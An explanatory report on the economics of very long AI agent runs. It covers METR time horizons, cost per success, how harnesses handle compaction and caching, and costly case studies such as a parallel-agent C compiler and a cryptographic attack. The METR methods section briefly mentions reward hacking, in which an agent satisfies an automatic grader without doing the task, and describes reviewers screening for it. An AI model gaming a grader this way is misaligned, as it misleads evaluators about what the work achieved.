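# Whether AI runs lasting hours or days will become economically practical

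## What a long run is, and when it is worth its price

Some AI systems now work on a single problem for hours or days, alone or in teams of many copies, with little human help. It is still unclear whether the results will justify the cost of the computing power. Some observers expect very long runs to pay for themselves on valuable problems, while others expect costs to grow faster than usefulness. Some think the runs are already cheap compared with a human salary, and others think prices hardly matter because mistakes spoil long runs before cost becomes the limit. A related question is how far a weaker model can replace a better one by running longer.

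### Basic terms

A language model processes text in tokens, small units that are each roughly three quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, for both input and output. Inference compute is the computing that a trained model uses when it runs. A developer pays to train a model once, but every use adds a cost for inference compute, which grows with the number of tokens.

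A simple chatbot produces an answer and stops, while an agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file, sees the result and chooses the next action. A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result, by a single agent or a team. A run's budget is the most it may use, in tokens or money.

Agents depend on a harness (some researchers say "scaffold"), the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and keeps the run going. A long run needs a good harness because the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one step, is limited. An agent that works for days produces far more text than the window holds, and the model can't use anything outside the window unless the harness brings it back.

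### Clock time, tokens and human time

People may call a run "long" because it takes many hours, uses many tokens, or involves a difficult task. Researchers often express that difficulty as the time a human expert would need to do the task. The same run can be long in one sense and short in another.

Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second. In 100 hours of continuous work, it writes 18 million tokens. A hundred such agents working in parallel write as many in one hour. At the same price per token, the two approaches cost the same, though one takes 100 times as long. A run can also last for hours while using almost no tokens, as when an agent starts a slow program and waits for it to finish.

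The time a human would need for a task also differs from the time an agent runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the main source of figures on human time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents can often write in one go code that a programmer would develop by trial and error, and they have less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the agent's setup.

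A large volume of work also doesn't make a task long in METR's sense. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each take one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. So we can't tell just from hearing that a model "ran for three days" whether it did something hard or many easy things.

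Tokens account for much of the cost of a run, and the time a person would need for the same task determines the cost of the alternative. Clock time matters mostly when there is a deadline.

### How METR measures the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of what models can do called the 50% time horizon. It is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

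METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check of the task.

METR then launches six independent agent runs on each task, around a thousand in all, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. An automatic grader scores the results, and human reviewers examine the runs that look like reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. The reviewers also check whether the model had enough tokens.

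Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for a task of any human length. With time on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H the formula gives one half. METR also reports the 80% horizon, the length at which the curve passes through 80%, and solving for it gives H divided by 4^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a 10-hour horizon at 80%, and its chance on a task of 160 hours would be one in five. The real steepness differs from model to model. METR gives no figure for 99% reliability, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, where a few broken tasks could distort the result.

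Despite its name, the horizon measures task difficulty. METR says explicitly that it does not measure how long an agent can work by itself. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in one hour, and a model with a horizon of minutes can keep running for days if the harness lets it, though probably without making progress. The horizon also doesn't measure how much a run costs.

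A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. METR looked at OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested a further assumption, that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, the assumption held fairly well for most lengths but broke down between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder than short ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The measure is more reliable for the longer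 tasks that matter here, at least within the range the data cover.

### The latest horizons, and how far to trust them

At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, declined to take it literally.

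METR's suite had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. For many of the longest tasks, the human time was only a guess. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In March METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

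On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research and development in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result, as reported by the news outlet The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate or margin of error for the one-week figure. If it follows METR's usual practice, it is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

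A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. METR (2026) found slower growth over a longer period. When it re-estimated the trend in January with an enlarged task suite, the doubling time since GPT-2 (2019) was 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. The two figures can both be right if progress has sped up. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours by late August, so the press figures at least agree with METR's earlier estimate, though that estimate was loose.

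The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. This doubt also applies to the new suite, since its human times are mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

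The models did worse on the judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers to use, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

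Ordinary office work falls between these tasks and the tidy ones in the original suite, and its horizons may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of models to estimate the 80% horizon on real tasks. It puts that horizon at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. The stricter success rate explains part of the drop from a working week to a few minutes, and the higher estimates were converted from a general index of model capability, not measured by METR. Some of the tasks that employees hand over may also be impossible for anyone. The gap is still large enough that a buyer who wants to know how often a run will succeed should look at results on similar work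 before looking at the chart.

### Cost per success

A run is economically practical when it gets the job done for less than the next best way of doing it, which for most tasks means paying a person. The price of a single run is a poor guide, because some runs fail and somebody has to find out which. The better measure is the cost per success, the expected total spent for each completed task, failed attempts included:

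cost per success = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / chance of success

A buyer who keeps trying until a run succeeds pays for a run and a check each time, and needs on average two attempts if the chance of success is 50% and five if it is 20%. The average cost of a success is therefore the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success.

In an invented example, a task takes eight hours for a specialist who costs $120 an hour, so the human cost is $960. An AI run costs $60, which makes the cost ratio (the cost of the run divided by the cost of the human) one to sixteen. Half of the runs succeed. If checking is free, perhaps because an automatic test does it, the cost per success is $60 / 0.5, or $120. If a person has to check every result at a cost of $200 each, the cost per success rises to $260 / 0.5, or $520. That is still cheaper than the specialist, but most of the money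 now goes to checking.

At a success rate of 20%, with the same $200 check, each success costs $1,300 and the specialist is cheaper. The specialist would still be cheaper if the model were free, because each success would take five checks on average, at a total cost of $1,000. With the run at $60, the success rate has to reach 27% before the agent is cheaper than the specialist, though a little over 6% would be enough if checking were free.

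The $960 human cost assumes a specialist who always succeeds and whose work nobody checks. If the specialist instead succeeds four times in five and the employer pays for the same $200 check, the human cost per success is $1,160 / 0.8, or $1,450, and even the agent with the 20% success rate costs less. METR's human times also favor the human, because they leave out failed attempts; ErnestScribbler found that counting these would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR also thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project, since its contractors started each task without that knowledge. If an employee familiar with the code needed four hours instead of eight, the human cost would be $480, less than the run's $520 per success.

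Some problems have no human price because no one knows how to solve them. The cost per success then has to stay below the value of the solution, which is much harder to estimate.

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed run does no damage. It also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so a failed first attempt doesn't change the odds for the second. GPT-5's results suggest otherwise, since it failed a third of the tasks on every run, and retries often fail together. An average success rate then underestimates the number of attempts needed. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of a firm's tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, the average is 50% and the formula predicts two attempts per success. Finishing every task would take between five and six attempts per task on average, nearly all of them on the hard half.

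## How a model is kept working for days, and what drives the bill

The earlier example priced a run at $60. Most of the cost of a long run comes from reading, because the model rereads the record of its earlier steps at every new step, and that record keeps growing.

### From one step to several days

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so at every step of an agent's loop the harness sends it the instructions, a list of the tools it can use and a record of everything that has happened so far. The harness then adds the result of the model's next action and sends the whole, slightly longer record again. This can happen thousands of times over a day or more.

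Eventually the record no longer fits in the context window. Leading models have windows of up to a million tokens, according to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026). An agent that adds 2,000 tokens a step fills a window of that size in 500 steps. Before the window fills, models already become less accurate as the context grows, even when all the information they need is still in it. Researchers call this context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85%, and notes that many harnesses act well before the window is full.

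The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness pauses the run, has a model summarise the record and continues with the summary in place of the original. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Harness Effect* how a harness sold by their employer, Writer, does this. When the history reaches 80% of the space allowed for input, a cheaper model writes a summary with sections for the current state, the files touched, the errors and the next steps. The harness keeps the user's requirements and the latest 4 to 12 messages word for word.

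After several compactions, the agent works from summaries of summaries, so developers also have it keep notes in files on disk. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes using four such files to keep OpenAI's coding agent on course for about 25 hours. The files held the specification, a plan with a test for each milestone, instructions for carrying out the plan, and a log of progress and decisions.

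If the notes are good enough, the harness can discard the context and start a fresh session that reads them. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day research project run this way at Salesforce. A timer started the lead agent, which read its state file, did whatever was due, rewrote the file and scheduled its next start. The agent used no tokens between these cycles. The harness did not let a session end until the file was up to date. The lead agent completed 211 cycles and had its context reset 47 times, while a person checked in once a day.

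Files also let a run recover from a crash, which becomes likely over several days. Some harnesses write every event to a log outside the agent's process, and a new process can rebuild the run's state from it. Without such a log, as Ali and colleagues point out, a crash after 40 steps means paying for those 40 steps again. In the Salesforce run, a separate program restarted dead sessions from the last saved state and was set to stop after repeated restarts.

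Park and colleagues found that agents on benchmark tasks referred again to an average of only 27% of the tokens in their tools' output (file contents, logs, search results). Sub-agents can keep the rest out of the main agent's context. The main agent delegates a narrow job, such as searching a large set of documents, and the sub-agent reads the material in its own context and returns a short report, at most 8 kilobytes in Writer's harness. Weak models handle this badly. Of the six models Writer tested, the best two completed about 85% of the tasks that required delegation and the worst two completed under half.

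Sub-agents can also run on cheaper models. In the Salesforce run, each job went first to the cheapest model that could plausibly do it. A stronger model reviewed the result and returned failed work once with comments. If the work failed again, the job moved to a more capable model. Of 438 worker sessions, 403 ran on the cheaper tier. Nijkamp and colleagues did not repeat the project with strong models throughout, so the savings are unknown. For many routine business tasks, *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that small models matched large ones at 90% lower cost, once an automated process had adapted the harness to them.

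### Why the bill can grow with the square of the number of steps

Suppose that each step adds k tokens to the record, counting both what the model writes and what its tools return. The model then reads about k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and Nk at step N. Over the whole run it reads

k + 2k + 3k + … + Nk = kN(N + 1)/2 ≈ kN²/2

tokens, so a run with twice as many steps reads four times as much. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens a step for 1,000 steps, its record ends up 2 million tokens long, but the model has read about a billion. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, that costs $3,000. Reading the finished record once would cost $6.

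Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store the results of processing the start of the input and reuse them when the next call begins with exactly the same text. If re-reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the cost in the example falls to about $300. InfoQ (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI's engineers describe caching as making inference linear instead of quadratic. That applies to the provider's computing, but the customer still pays for every stored token at every step, so the bill still grows quadratically, though at a lower price per stored token.

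Compaction can keep the cost per step from growing, so doubling the number of steps only doubles the total cost. If the harness holds the context near 50,000 tokens, the model reads about 50 million tokens in 1,000 steps, which costs $150 even without the discount.

| How the harness handles the record | Tokens read in 1,000 steps | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, full price | 1 billion | $3,000 |
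| Keeps everything, cached text at a tenth of the price | 1 billion | $300 |
| Holds the context near 50,000 tokens, full price | 50 million | $150 |
| Holds the context near 50,000 tokens, cached text at a tenth of the price | 50 million | $15 |

The figures leave out the cost of new text and summaries, which matters only in the last row. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, and output costs five times as much as input (the ratio for current models from OpenAI and Anthropic), its output adds $7.50. The top two rows are partly hypothetical, because a million-token window fills up after 500 steps. By then the model has read 250 million tokens, a quarter of the total.

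A tenth of the input price is now a cautious assumption for the cost of re-reading stored text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price as 5% of the input price for Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for the newest Fable and Mythos models. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, a comparison of providers, lists $0.20 per million stored tokens for both Opus 5.5 and the more expensive Fable 5.2. At that rate, re-reading a billion tokens would cost $200 on either model.

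The discount is easy to lose. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. If an agent on the five-minute rate waits ten minutes for a program to finish, the stored copy expires and the whole context has to be stored again. For 500,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, the next step would then cost $5 to read instead of 10 cents. A small change near the start of the input also forces the context to be stored again. An early version of OpenAI's Codex sometimes listed its tools in a different order from one call to the next, which made the cache useless.

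Cheap re-reading also weakens the financial case for compaction. Park and colleagues give a formula for when it pays, which in words is:

saving = (price of a stored token × tokens removed × steps left) − cost of compacting − cost of recovering what the agent still needed

Compacting a context from 90,000 tokens to 10,000 on Opus 5.5 costs about 27 cents, which covers reading the old context, writing the summary and storing it. Each later step is then 1.6 cents cheaper, so the compaction pays for itself after 17 steps if the agent never needs the missing text. Without the cache discount, each later step would be 32 cents cheaper and the compaction would pay for itself within two steps. With the discount, compaction still saves money on a long run, but context rot and the size of the context window are stronger reasons to do it than cost.

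### What compaction loses

Compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and what survives varies between runs. It also shortens recent findings, so the agent may have to rediscover them. Park and colleagues saw this with their most aggressive method, which cut the context by 91% each time. Agents made 9% more tool calls, partly to retrieve what the method had dropped, though the runs still cost less overall.

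A misleading summary can do more harm than missing information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes summaries that list the model's plans alongside facts it has observed, without marking which is which. Most of the 29 compaction prompts from widely used systems asked for decisions and next steps, and most of the failed runs in the study followed a particular entry in the summary. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that summaries also tend to drop the evidence behind a conclusion, so the agent cannot recheck its reasoning. A summary can also silently omit a constraint from the first hour, such as an instruction to leave one database alone.

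Compaction is also hard to time. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that compacting only when the context window is full leaves stale and mistaken text in it for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals may happen halfway through a piece of work.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared two harnesses that compact with one that does not, on 45 programming tasks that experts expected to take more than an hour. With one small model, Qwen3.8-27B, the harness without compaction lost 11 of 45 attempts because the context overflowed, while the two with compaction lost at most one each. But those two also failed on most of the 11 tasks, so compaction let the attempts continue but turned few of them into successes. A run of several days goes through far more compactions than these did. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) offers a way to measure the damage from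 compaction directly, by compacting the record of a successful long run partway through and checking whether an agent can still finish the job.

### One long chain or many agents

Extra agents would finish the thousand one-hour mathematics problems sooner, but they do little to speed up a long chain of reasoning such as debugging, because no step can start until the previous one is finished.

Park and colleagues measured how much of an agent's work could run in parallel by having a model label which earlier steps each step of a benchmark run depended on. In runs with more than 100,000 tokens of context, an average of 2.7 calls could run at the same time, and 23 had to run one after another. However many agents were added, such a task would finish at most about 2.7 times as fast. These were ordinary coding and document tasks. A search through thousands of separate possibilities would gain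 far more from a large team of agents.

Splitting work among agents also lowers the bill when the work divides cleanly. In the earlier example, ten agents taking 100 steps each would read 10 million tokens apiece. Their total of 100 million is a tenth of what one agent reads over 1,000 steps. In practice, teams tend to lose this advantage because each agent needs its own instructions and background, and in some designs every agent reads the whole team's conversation. Ali and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that, compared with a chat, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many.

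Agents working in a team also have to avoid interfering with each other's work. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes how the coding company Cursor first let agents with equal status share files, using locks to prevent simultaneous edits. The locks became a bottleneck, and the agents avoided risky changes. Cursor then switched to using planners that assign tasks, workers that do them without consulting each other, and judges that decide when a round is finished.

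A model that reasons at length without using tools avoids repeated charges for re-reading its earlier text, because the provider bills the text within a single reply only once. An agent that needs a test result or a file has to end its reply, wait for it, and send the record again.

### What agents have cost in practice

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 programming tasks four times each. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which contains real faults from public software projects, and all the models used the same harness, which passed the full history to the model at every step. An average attempt used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding problem that a model answers in one reply. These ratios compare different kinds of task, so they don't show how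 much more an agent would cost to reach the same answer.

Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading stored text was the largest expense in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks. Park and colleagues found the same in records of everyday coding-agent use and in their own benchmark runs. Re-reading's share of the bill rose with context length, to as much as 73%.

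The number of tool calls affects cost as much as the amount of text does, because the model usually rereads the whole record with each call. Park and colleagues found that among runs of similar length in tokens, those with more tool calls cost up to 26 times as much. An agent that opens ten files in one step reads its record once instead of ten times. But when the researchers told a small model, GPT-6 Luna, to group its calls, it took 19% fewer steps and cost 2% more, partly because it added calls it did not need.

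Costs also varied between attempts at the same task. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while the expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens a task for Kimi-K2 and under half a million for GPT-5. A buyer who is charged for failed runs therefore often pays more for them than for successful ones.

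Large bills are hard to predict. The time a human would need is a weak guide, since 6.7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions were consistently too low, and the best correlation with actual use was 0.39. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, that this unpredictability is the main obstacle to charging for agents by result. For now, the practical protection is to stop the run when it reaches a set budget.

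The choice of harness can change the cost considerably for the same model. Ali and colleagues ran 22 office tasks on six models, first in Writer's previous harness and then in its new one. The average cost per task fell by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12, and the number of tokens fell by 38%. The cost fell for every model, by 33% to 61%. The quality score went from 0.78 to 0.81, which Ali and colleagues treat as no change.

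In this test, a company compared its own product with its own older system, which it ran only once and which sent 49 kilobytes of instructions at every step. The typical task took less than a minute. The percentages are safer to use than the dollar amounts, which are odd because $0.21 for 14,200 tokens is about $15 per million, nearly four times the Opus 5.5 price for new input.

The newer harness cut the cost of a multi-stage research task, the one most like a long run, from $0.61 to $0.33, but the quality score dropped from 0.80 to 0.60. If we treat those scores as chances of success, the cost per success falls from $0.76 to $0.55 when checking is free, but the older harness is cheaper per success if each check costs more than $0.51.

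Other comparisons show that cost depends on the pairing of harness and model. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs. No harness was consistently better at solving the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, while for Opus 5.5 the gap was 8%. The harness with the shortest instructions sometimes used the most tokens, because the model took more steps in it. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. *Harness or Model?* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear whether model makers' own harnesses are cheaper than neutral ones.

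Better handling of the record seems to cut costs most on the longest runs. Park and colleagues combined several ways of removing stale text and avoiding unnecessary steps, and tested them on 200 coding and document tasks. Costs fell by 7% for runs of under 100,000 tokens in total and by 33% for runs of over a million. Across all the tasks, accuracy fell by about 3%.

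## The case for paying for very long runs

Supporters of very long runs accept that these runs can be expensive. They argue that the cost hardly matters on some problems, because the answer is worth far more than the computing and a cheaper run would never have found it.

### The proposal to let models think for weeks

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The same day OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds but that the company wanted future versions "to think for hours, days, even weeks". Brown conceded that inference would cost more, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug, breakthrough batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (statement reproduced on the reference page *o1*, 2024).

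Brown, a member of the o1 team, said on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital that some problems benefit from longer thought. He and his teammates suggested that the limits of AI might be higher than people had assumed if developers spent more on inference as well as on training.

Running times have since grown much as Brown hoped. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, trace the growth from seconds for OpenAI's o1 to minutes for its successor o3, hours for a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and now days or weeks for agents in a harness.

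Brown returned to the subject in a June 2026 podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, saying that what a model can do now depends on how much money its user spends on it. Spending $10 million on GPT-3 would have achieved little more than spending $10. A current model can do a lot more with $10,000 than with $10, and more again with $10 million. In a reasonably good harness, GPT-5.5 can work for weeks before its scores on some benchmarks stop rising. In a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown therefore proposes that developers publish performance at each level of spending instead of a single score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published results suggesting that testing models with modest compute limits understates what they can do on cybersecurity tasks.

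Brown now qualifies the 2024 statement in several ways. Extra time does little for factual questions, since a model that can't give Abraham Lincoln's birth date at first won't be able to after a week. Waiting a week for a reply is also rarely practical in everyday work, where people get more done through quick exchanges with the model. Models are also poor at picking promising research directions, a skill called "research taste". At Brown's request, one model sped up the poker algorithms from Brown's doctoral research to a degree Brown found shocking, but it failed when asked for a new algorithm better than any published one, even with a lot of time.

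### The threshold argument

A $100,000 run that solves a problem no $100 run can solve shouldn't be judged by its hourly cost, because cheap hours are no use to a buyer if they never lead to an answer. People often judge runs this way, comparing the hourly cost with a salary.

Suppose a short $100 run never solves a certain problem, a long $100,000 run solves it half the time, and checking the answers is free. The short run's cost per success is infinite, while the long run's is $200,000, which is a good price for an answer worth $1 million.

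Much depends on the word "never". If the $100 run succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, a buyer could repeat it until it worked and would pay $100,000 on average, half the cost of the long run. When checking is free, the long run is the better buy only if

(long run's chance of success) / (short run's chance of success) > (long run's price) / (short run's price)

A budget a thousand times as large therefore has to raise the chance of success more than a thousandfold. This can happen if the chance stays close to zero until the budget reaches a threshold and then climbs steeply.

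Brown gives sudoku as an example of a problem with no threshold, because a model could solve it by trying random numbers until they fit. A thousand short runs would find the answer as often as one long run of the same total length. A long proof is more likely to have a threshold because its later steps build on the earlier ones, so a thousand runs that each stop near the beginning would never finish it.

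The cost of checking every attempt favors the long run. In the example, the $100 run is the better buy if it succeeds more than once in 2,000 attempts. If each check costs $200, the run has to succeed about once in 670. A buyer who can't check the results can still take the most common answer, but extra attempts soon stop helping. According to the Stanford CS224R slides, this method raised the model Minerva's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped rising before 100 attempts.

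A valuable answer also makes a low chance of success tolerable. If the answer is worth $10 million, a $100,000 run is worth buying whenever its chance of success is above 1%. No chance of success justifies paying for a worthless answer. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 at its maximum setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning tasks, according to the forum post *Scaling inference*. It scored 88%, compared with 75% for the average worker on an online marketplace for small jobs. Researchers learned something about o3 from the result, but nobody would pay $3,000 for the solution to one puzzle.

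Brown's example of an unused budget is Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In spring 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it, at a cost Brown called "dirt cheap". Other people then found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could reach the disproof with some steering. Brown estimated that an automatic harness that had the model list possible strategies and investigate each one could have found the disproof for between $1,000 and $100,000, but nobody had tried spending that much.

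The same example gives a buyer a reason to wait. OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, and Brown estimated that each release cuts the cost of such a result by a factor of 10 to 100. A run that costs $100,000 today would cost between $1,000 and $10,000 after the next release. Buying now makes sense only if having the answer a few months earlier is worth at least $90,000. Brown said that OpenAI discouraged its mathematicians and physicists from spending all their time pushing current models to their limits on open problems, because better models would do the same work much more cheaply. About ten weeks after he said this, however, OpenAI put 10,000 agents on an open problem.

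### Software

OpenAI's 25-hour coding run, which Choi described in February 2026, is the smallest of the well-known demonstrations. The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, started with an empty project and built a graphic design tool with live collaboration, comments and version history. It used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. After each milestone, it ran automatic tests and fixed any failures before continuing. Choi called the result "not perfect or production-ready" and gave no price. OpenAI now charges $50 per million output tokens for its much newer GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate 13 million tokens would cost $650. An ordinary customer could easily afford that, so the run is better evidence about how long a model can keep working than about whether very large bills are worth paying.

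Anthropic's best-known software run came the same month. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler is 100,000 lines long. It can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

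The $20,000 doesn't cover Carlini's time, most of which went into the tests, because agents without a nearly perfect check would have solved the wrong problem. When hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs, so the extra agents added nothing. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, the standard free compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one, so that each agent had its own faults to find.

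The compiler still has serious gaps. It produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimizations switched off, and it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were also still faulty. However, the programmer Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

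Carlini's experience only partly supports the threshold argument. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not handle any large real project. The important improvement came from a new model. Towards the end, Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults, but new features kept breaking old ones, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Spending another $20,000 would probably have improved it little. The compiler also competes with a better one that is free, but Carlini built it to measure what models could do, and the money was well spent for that purpose.

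In a newer and much more expensive case, Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, ran 100 copies of Codex for 30 days. The bill was $1.3 million for 603 billion tokens, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. It would have been about $300,000 without a setting that charges more for faster replies. The agents reviewed proposed changes, looked for security holes, wrote repairs and removed duplicate reports for a team of three people. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* treats the figures as a baseline for companies considering such agents. They are useful for that, but the month consisted of many small jobs, any of which a short run could have done. OpenAI paid the bill as a research expense, whereas a buyer would have to justify the spending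 by comparing it with the cost of staff.

### Cryptography

The HAWK result of July 2026 is much closer to the case Brown had in mind. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages that is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that cuts HAWK's effective key size in half. The work took about 60 hours, including the checks, and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

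One Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, supervised the agents and gave mostly practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Anthropic could check the attack by running it in full against a small version of HAWK. Leiden University, which helped develop HAWK, also reported the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

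No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk. But if governments and companies had adopted HAWK and someone had found the weakness later, replacing it could easily have cost more than $100,000. We can't put a firm figure on the saving from finding it early, because reviewers might have found the weakness anyway before the standard was final.

Alongside the HAWK result, Anthropic published a second one that also cost about $100,000. It concerns a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which cryptographers study to judge how safe the full cipher is. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on the weakened form 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack remains far from practical. The work took about a week and a billion output tokens. Anthropic could not run the attack to test it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it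 was correct.

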